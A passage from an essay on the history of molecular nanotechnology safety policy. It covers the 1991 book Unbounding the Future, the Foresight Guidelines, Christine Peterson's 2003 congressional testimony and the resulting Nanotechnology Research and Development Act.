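A more serious problem, raised in Chapter 11, is that a country with molecular manufacturing could maintain a high standard of living without imports or exports. Economic sanctions would have little force against it, and export restrictions would hardly hamper its military buildup. The authors say that by weakening trade, the technology could weaken "the glue that holds nations together", which nations need for arms control. They wrote this part of the chapter more to raise questions than to offer solutions, and they leave this one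 open.

The question has stayed open. The Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a much later book chapter on similar dangers, still relies on trade to restrain governments. It cites the British merchants who lost business during the hostilities with the American colonies and were among the strongest advocates of peace. If chapter 11 is right, future merchants will have less to lose from war. The later chapter also warns that desktop factories could make separating uranium isotopes as easy as 3D printing is today, which would remove the bottleneck that has made nuclear weapons easier to control.

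The plan is also least useful against the states it was meant to contain. Joint research lets partners inspect one another, so a government excluded from the research escapes inspection and could still build its own assemblers. *Unbounding the Future* says that a determined government could get results almost anywhere, and mentions that visitors from China were already asking about nanotechnology.

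In the book's rivalry scenario, vastly better technology and a thousandfold cost advantage make even a leakproof missile shield seem practical. A nuclear-armed dictatorship that saw a group of democracies nearing that point could expect its deterrent to become worthless. It might race to catch up, or attack while it still could. *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a conference paper by Mark Gubrud, similarly contrasts molecular manufacturing with nuclear explosives, which had produced a strategic stalemate. Exporting limited assemblers might reduce resentment by sharing the wealth without sharing unrestricted assemblers, but it would not restore the dictatorship's deterrent.

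### Who watches the watchers?

Enforcing any of these measures requires surveillance, which cheap manufacturing would make less expensive. "Unbounding the Future" says that a sensible policy must balance the risk of private abuse against the risk of government abuse. It warns that "the watchers themselves often aren't very well watched", but says little about how to oversee them better.

Peterson returned to the question about a quarter of a century later, in a paper with Miller and Duettmann. *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* discusses nanotechnology together with cyberattacks and artificial general intelligence. It still ranks abuse above accidents, but it is much more pessimistic about inspection. Satellites can help to monitor nuclear weapons work, whereas hostile nanotechnology might involve a few people in a small laboratory with general-purpose equipment. Inspectors would have to verify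 what those people were doing at the molecular level, which, according to the paper, would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state. The paper adds that existing surveillance has not stopped even the illegal drug trade, whose hidden finances could also support secret weapons laboratories.

They reject ordinary top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse. The writer David Brin had suggested letting citizens watch the authorities too, which might curb abuse but would destroy privacy. Peterson and her coauthors prefer an automated network that examines information and shows people only what meets criteria agreed in advance.

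William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, tried something like this with a program called ThinThread. It kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with serious crime. The program ended just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the agency eventually adopted a similar system without the protections. This only partly supports the proposal, since it shows that such safeguards can be designed but also that an agency may choose not to use them.

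*Defend Against Physical Threats* compares the ideal monitor to a bomb-sniffing dog, which reports explosives and reveals nothing else about a bag. But it concedes that the watchers in such a network would have trouble policing one another. They could see another watcher using force illegitimately, but they might not notice it leaking private information.

### Would the defenses come in time?

All these controls were meant to allow time to develop defenses. "Unbounding the Future" assumed that someone would eventually escape regulation and arms control and build new kinds of weapons. The hope was that by then several decades of peaceful development, or "perhaps a few years of help from smart machines", would have produced two kinds of protection. Ecosystem protectors would distinguish harmful things in the environment from harmless ones, and immune machines would do similar work inside the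 body. People could then adapt both to fight hostile nanomachines. The book called this by far the greatest challenge it discussed, said that failure could mean disaster, and pointed to this warning as an answer to critics who thought it optimistic.

Sandberg calls this approach differential technology development, which means trying to make risk-reducing technologies arrive before the dangers they address. He credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first stating the principle, although the 1991 plan follows much the same logic. This approach has a large political advantage over a ban because a single willing funder may be enough to get a defense developed.

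Sandberg's clearest example is encryption designed to resist quantum computers, which researchers are developing before anyone has a quantum computer powerful enough to break today's codes. He thinks such efforts work best when the defense acts directly on the problem, people can agree on whether it works, and researchers can improve an existing technical core. Protective nanomachines do poorly on the last condition. Cryptographers can write the new codes on ordinary computers, but nobody can build a molecular immune machine until molecular manufacturing exists, which is also when the attack becomes possible.

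Biology offers some defenses that people can work on sooner. Sandberg mentions universal vaccines, better detection of pathogens, and engineered organisms whose genetic code is incompatible with natural life, so that they cannot exchange genes with it. The last resembles the rule about unnatural fuel, but he warns that designers must make sure these organisms don't gain an advantage over natural ones.

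Peterson and her coauthors have a partial answer to the problem of timing. Engineers will probably be able to simulate advanced nanotechnology well before they can build it, and could use the interval to design defenses. *Unbounding the Future* suggests the "active shield" from *Engines of Creation*, a network of machines that detects and stops attacks. The machines would watch one another and act against any that malfunctioned. Everyone could inspect the design, and all parties would deploy it simultaneously.

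The same design work would also prepare each side to attack. Whoever could build the machines first could strike first, and fear of this would tempt even a government that wanted peace to do so. Peterson and her coauthors call this a "Hobbesian Trap" and write that they see "no simple answer". The strategists in the 1991 rivalry scenario faced the same problem. *Defend Against Physical Threats* also warns that an active shield might itself amount to a permanent military takeover.

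Good designs might also go unused. According to Peterson and her coauthors, computer scientists have known most of the techniques for largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but the industry built a multitrillion-dollar ecosystem on insecure foundations. They say a security mechanism costing even 3 percent more is unlikely to spread widely. They expect people to respond to a serious breach by putting more effort into the familiar methods that failed. An active shield would run on computers, so this problem would have to be solved first.

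Drexler has become more hopeful about the technical side, mainly because of AI. His *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) argued that AI would allow rapid design and deployment of defensive systems and of ways to verify them. *Coercive Cooperation* (May 2025) argued that the key challenge is moving from competition to cooperation, with advanced AI doing most of the hard technical work. He develops the argument in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, written around the end of 2025. AI might shorten the dangerous interval before defenses are ready, but it would also speed up attackers' work, so much depends on whether countries deploy the defenses together.

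His political plan has also changed since 1991. It relies less on a group of friendly democracies and more on negotiated transparency between rivals with good reason to distrust each other. Each side would reveal enough to show that it wasn't preparing an attack, while tools such as automated redaction and query limits would protect its other secrets. This at least addresses the states that the 1991 plan left out.

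Drexler also argues that great abundance makes a bid for dominance less attractive. He assumes that a country's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of its resources. If total resources grow a thousandfold, a country that keeps a 50 percent share gains ln(1000), or about 6.9 units. Raising its share to 90 percent adds only ln(1.8), or about 0.6. If losing the bid would leave the country no better off than today, the attempt makes sense only when the chance of losing is below about 8 percent, and a devastating war would make the gamble worse. Drexler acknowledges that governments also fight out of fear. He writes that abundance addresses motivation but "doesn't address security", which still requires defenses that work and evidence that the other side isn't about to strike. He suggests that analysts prepare the plans now, while official policy remains competitive, so that leaders have an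 alternative if they come to want one.

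## How did these ideas reach the Foresight Guidelines and the US Congress?

In 1999 some of the people behind *Unbounding the Future* tried to turn its safety ideas into rules that engineers could follow. The Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a nonprofit that funded research toward nanotechnology, held a workshop in Monterey, California, from February 19 to 21. The Foresight Institute names twelve participants, including Drexler and Peterson; Ralph Merkle and James Bennett, whom the book quotes; and Glenn Reynolds, the law professor who later wrote against a ban. The list does not include Pergamit or any well-known opponent of the technology. The absence of opponents may help explain why the group agreed on a draft.

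Neil Jacobstein, chairman of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, was the guidelines' main author. Jacobstein (2006) recalls in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* that participants were still debating whether the draft was ready for wide publication when Joy's essay on relinquishment appeared in spring 2000. Joy joined a discussion of the draft that May and suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Jacobstein worked this and other comments into version 3.7, which Foresight published on June 14, 2000.

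Joy's suggestion was good because an insurer that has to pay for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers and charge the careless ones more. But version 3.7 proposes only that insurers might offer discounts to developers who certify that they follow the guidelines. A developer could skip the insurance and lose nothing. Even compulsory insurance would do little about the worst accidents, since no insurer could pay for the loss of the biosphere.

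### What the guidelines kept and what they added

Much of version 3.7 resembles the 1991 plan, but the sealed assembler lab, which was central in 1991, gets only a passing mention.

| Subject | *Unbounding the Future* (1991) | Foresight Guidelines, version 3.7 (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel | No replicator should run on an abundant natural compound | Devices should depend on one artificial fuel or "vitamin" that nature does not supply |
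| Products and production tools | Anyone may have approved products; only a few firms and laboratories own unrestricted equipment | Anyone may have products that do not threaten global security; only developers who accept the guidelines get the tools |
| Sealed labs | Researchers may build almost anything inside them | Developers should avoid mutation outside "sealed laboratory conditions" |
| Strict rules | They drive research underground or abroad | The same warning, applied to future versions of the guidelines |

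The most inventive addition asked designers to encrypt a replicator's blueprint so that any copying error would scramble all of it. A replicator that carries its own blueprint has to copy it each time it reproduces. If the blueprint is unencrypted, an error might change a single instruction, and the altered machine might still work and pass the change on. With the encryption the drafters wanted, a machine that received a faulty copy could build nothing. *Unbounding the Future* had argued that useful errors were very unlikely to accumulate, and this rule would give designers a way to prevent them from doing so.

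The drafters also wanted encryption to discourage piracy and careless distribution, and they wanted replicating systems to generate audit trails, presumably so that investigators could trace a machine's origin. Their other safeguards included replicators that need broadcast instructions and devices with programmed termination dates. The termination date is a little surprising, because the book's "Star Trek scenario" begins with the failure of such a clock. But the drafters did not rely on it alone, and a separate rule forbids any replicator that could copy itself in an uncontrolled natural environment.

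The drafters' model for self-regulation was the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA, which grew out of the biologists' moratorium of the 1970s. Privately funded researchers had voluntarily kept submitting their experiments for review, and officials had gradually relaxed the rules. The drafters concluded that advance preparation can work, while admitting that a molecular machine would differ from a living organism as much as a 747 differs from a sparrow.

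The difference between the institutions seems more important. The NIH paid for much of the research it regulated and could withhold money from anyone who broke the rules. Foresight had no comparable power. Biologists were also regulating experiments they already knew how to perform, so a researcher could see a rule's drawbacks and what it would prevent. In the Foresight Institute's press release *Foresight Publishes Guidelines for Development of Nanotechnology* (2000), Jim Von Ehr, head of the nanotechnology company Zyvex, proposed a remedy for Foresight's lack of power. He wanted grant-making agencies, "even military ones", to require a pledge to follow the guidelines before they funded advanced work.

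### The 99.99 percent ban

The drafters restated the book's argument against suppression in numerical terms. They wrote that a completely effective ban could in theory avoid the risks, but that a 99.99 percent effective ban "would result in development and deployment by the 0.01%" who evaded it. Later versions changed "would" to "could", which is an improvement because the original wording assumes that the evaders would succeed. The drafters gave no basis for the figure. If a ban cut the world's research to a ten-thousandth of its former size, the remaining researchers would have few colleagues to learn from and might need a very long time. The argument is stronger for a nearly finished technology, which a small team might complete alone.

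The Foresight Guidelines were more cautious about treaties. Version 3.7 says there are reasonable arguments on both sides and endorses no specific treaty. The drafters feared that adding molecular nanotechnology to existing weapons treaties would put only "the U.S. and other rule following nations" at a disadvantage. For the 2004 version, Reynolds contributed an analysis by his law students, who had found that the existing treaties might not cover weapons made with the technology. That version opposes listing the whole technology in the treaties, on the ground that it is more like chemistry than like chemical weapons, but accepts that treaties might cover particular military uses.

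By 2006 Jacobstein had added two precedents. He wrote that governments had violated the biological weapons treaty on a massive scale from the start, but that cooperation on nuclear weapons had been partly effective. He attributed some of that success to the scarcity of the raw materials, an advantage that would not apply to machines made of carbon. He also thought better sensors might eventually make treaties easier to verify.

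Still, the guidelines contain no equivalent of the book's plan for joint research among the democracies. The drafters left effective international controls for further research. This is understandable in rules for engineers, but it leaves the guidelines with little to offer on the book's main concern.

### Scorecards and safer factories

In 2004, Jacobstein rewrote the guidelines for version 4 as three scorecards, an idea he took from corporate quality programs. Professionals, industry organizations and governments could score themselves from 0 to 5 on each item, up to a total of 55 points for governments and 40 for each of the other two groups. The Foresight Institute explained that the scoring didn't need to be precise, because the purpose was to get people to assess their own compliance. But with no outside examiner, a high score proved little, and some of the points required no effort.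 For example, a company that made carbon nanotubes could give itself full marks for avoiding self-replicating machines, because nobody knew how to build one.

Version 4 also followed a change in Drexler's designs. In the paper "Safe Exponential Manufacturing", he and Chris Phoenix had argued that self-replicating assemblers would be needlessly complicated and inefficient. Manufacturers could instead use simple tools to make better tools, then arrange them in a factory. A machine taken out of that factory would be "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket". Version 3.7 was mostly meant to make replicators safe, whereas version 4's scorecards gave points for designing manufacturing systems without them.

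Jacobstein went further in draft version 6, from April 2006, and wrote that the main risks of such factories lay in what people would make with them. He mentioned tiny security devices and large quantities of cheap, very strong conventional weapons. This version is closer than the earlier ones to the book's emphasis on abuse. He still thought responsible organizations might use tightly controlled replicators in medicine or environmental monitoring, and that sophisticated terrorists could, "with considerable difficulty", build some that spread in the wild. But he gave much more space than before to the nanoparticles that companies were already selling, and the title no longer contained "molecular".

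### Peterson's testimony in 2003

Congress saw the guidelines before the public did, because Merkle attached a draft to his testimony in June 1999. The House Committee on Science held a more consequential hearing on April 9, 2003, while it was considering a bill to fund nanotechnology research. *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), the official record, lists the four witnesses as Peterson, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the chemist Vicki Colvin and the political scientist Langdon Winner.

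In her written statement, which also appeared separately as *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Peterson cited the guidelines as draft safety rules for preventing accidents. For deliberate abuse, which she considered the more serious problem, she cited *Unbounding the Future* and repeated its remedy, an open international research program with broad cooperation among the democracies and a parallel project on verifying arms control.

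She also told the committee that a technology race was already under way. She wrote that if the democracies failed to develop molecular manufacturing, it "would amount to unilateral disarmament", and that it would be "militarily disastrous" if none of them developed it first. This sounds much like the arms race that she and her coauthors had warned against in 1991.

Her reasoning about delay partly reconciles the two positions. She argued that a project begun in 2003 would have to be large, and therefore easy to watch, while later projects could be smaller, faster and easier to hide as laboratory tools improved everywhere. The safest course might therefore be a fast, well-funded project that "all interested parties" could observe, which she thought could succeed in 10 to 15 years. If rivals shared such a project, they would have less reason to race. But she was speaking to a national legislature,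 and a member who believed her military warning would have had good reason to fund an American program and keep the results at home. The rivalry story in *Unbounding the Future* begins in much the same way.

She asked for only one change to the bill, a review in which supporters and critics of molecular manufacturing would present their technical cases to "unbiased physicists". She thought the dispute over feasibility was blocking both a serious research project and any useful study of the consequences.

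Colvin, who directed a center at Rice University on nanotechnology and the environment, wanted the money to go elsewhere. She pointed out that self-replicating machines were not among the technical goals of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research program, and said most academic researchers saw substantial problems with the idea. Nanoparticles were already in cosmetics, and scientists knew very little about their effects on the body. Peterson agreed that those effects needed more funding. She answered the doubts about feasibility by saying that she had followed the subject for over twenty years without finding a substantive technical argument against it, and that if she ever found one, she could "go do something else".

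Peterson had told the committee that molecular manufacturing looked "inexorable". Winner told the same committee that he objected to describing any technology as inevitable, because this implies that people who have only just heard of it have no legitimate part in the decision. He proposed panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear evidence and advise on policy. Peterson also wanted broad public discussion, but Winner's panels might have concluded that the country shouldn't pursue the technology.

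### Did the guidelines shape the law?

Three weeks later, on May 1, the House Committee on Science amended the bill. Its report on the bill, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), lists amendments by David Wu of Oregon and Brad Sherman of California. Wu added a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, very close to what Peterson had requested. Sherman added a study of whether the country needed "standards, guidelines, or strategies" to ensure "the development of safe nanotechnology".

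The wording of Sherman's amendment suggests that it drew on Kurzweil's written testimony. In it, Kurzweil praised the Foresight Institute for "ethical standards and strategies for assuring the development of safe nanotechnology" and quoted several of the guidelines. One of them would restrict the "distribution of molecular manufacturing development capability" to responsible actors. Sherman's list includes "distribution of molecular manufacturing development", an odd phrase that makes sense mainly as a shortened version of that guideline. It also includes "human brain extenders", and Kurzweil had described tiny robots as "brain extenders". Both texts also mention encryption and defensive technologies.

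There is no record of who drafted the amendment, but Kurzweil's testimony was very probably the model. If so, the guidelines reached the bill through a sympathetic witness who quoted them, rather than through Peterson, who only cited them. The guidelines supplied some of the topics for the study that the bill ordered, and fear of runaway machines gave members a reason to order it. The hearing's briefing paper discussed Joy's essay and Michael Crichton's novel *Prey* (2002), about predatory swarms of tiny robots. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Will nanotech control us, or can it be controlled?* (2003) reproduces a newsletter that describes a "spirited debate" about "grey goo" at the committee's May meeting.

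The House passed the bill by 405 votes to 19 on May 7, according to the NIH's legislative summary, *Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003*. By the time it became law on December 3, both studies had been rewritten. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* shows that the feasibility study now concerned "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves. This is nearly the opposite of Drexler's method, in which an arm places them. Peterson complained to Nanotechnology Now (2003) that "entrenched interests" had deleted the original study.

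Congress kept the safety study but softened its language, replacing "safe" development with "responsible" development and removing the item on distribution. The remaining topics were self-replicating machines, their release into natural environments, encryption, defensive technologies, the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Congress had dropped the question of whether molecular manufacturing was possible but still wanted advice on self-replicating machines.

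On May 1, the committee rejected an amendment to require the citizen panels Winner had proposed, and another to reserve 5 percent of the money for research on social and ethical questions. The final act still names citizens' panels as one way to hold regular public discussions. *Unbounding the Future* had argued for this kind of early debate, though most of the public discussion that followed was about a different kind of nanotechnology from the one in the book.

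### The National Research Council's answer

The National Research Council published its review in 2006 as *A Matter of Size*. The review covered molecular manufacturing despite the narrower wording of the law. Jacobstein had discussed the guidelines at a National Academy of Sciences workshop on the subject in February 2005.

The committee accepted that theorists could make calculations about such systems, but it concluded that the systems' eventual speeds, error rates and efficiencies "cannot be reliably predicted at this time", and that nobody could yet identify the best research path. It favored funding researchers who could produce experiments that connected with the theory. On responsible development, it focused mainly on the health and environmental effects of engineered nanoparticles, and it produced no detailed rules for replicators.

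This was a fair answer, and better for Drexler's side than a finding of impossibility. But it didn't remove the obstacle Peterson had described, because the experts had agreed only that they needed more experiments.

### Who adopted the guidelines?

Zyvex appears to be the only company that publicly endorsed the guidelines, but Merkle worked there, and Von Ehr said that two of its senior scientists had helped prepare them. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Merkle and the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas also supported an early version, but Freitas had reviewed the guidelines and Merkle had revised them. Congress did not take up Von Ehr's idea of making a pledge a condition of federal grants.

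Jacobstein wrote in version 6 that open discussion of long-term risks and possible regulation had "made acceptance difficult". A company selling coatings or sunscreen had little to gain by endorsing a document about runaway replicators, particularly when its scientists thought such machines impossible. Other people did expect replicators, but none existed yet to regulate. The NIH rules had spread because biologists needed grants and wanted to resume promising experiments, and neither incentive applied to the Guidelines.

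He believed that the guidelines had succeeded in a different aim, starting a discussion useful to policymakers. The 2003 act partly supports this view. In April 2006 Christine Peterson announced version 6 on the morning that David Forrest, a Foresight research associate, was due to present it at a Senate committee's meeting on nanotechnology. Jacobstein hoped that later versions would become specific enough to support enforceable law, with laboratory certification, random inspections and stiff penalties. Version 6 seems to have been the last, and it is now in the Foresight Institute's online archive, still marked as a draft.

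The institute still supports molecular nanotechnology and awards its Feynman Prizes for work in the field, but by 2025 it was also funding research on AI safety, neurotechnology and longevity. Its more recent projects include hubs in San Francisco and Berlin for researchers who apply AI to science and safety.
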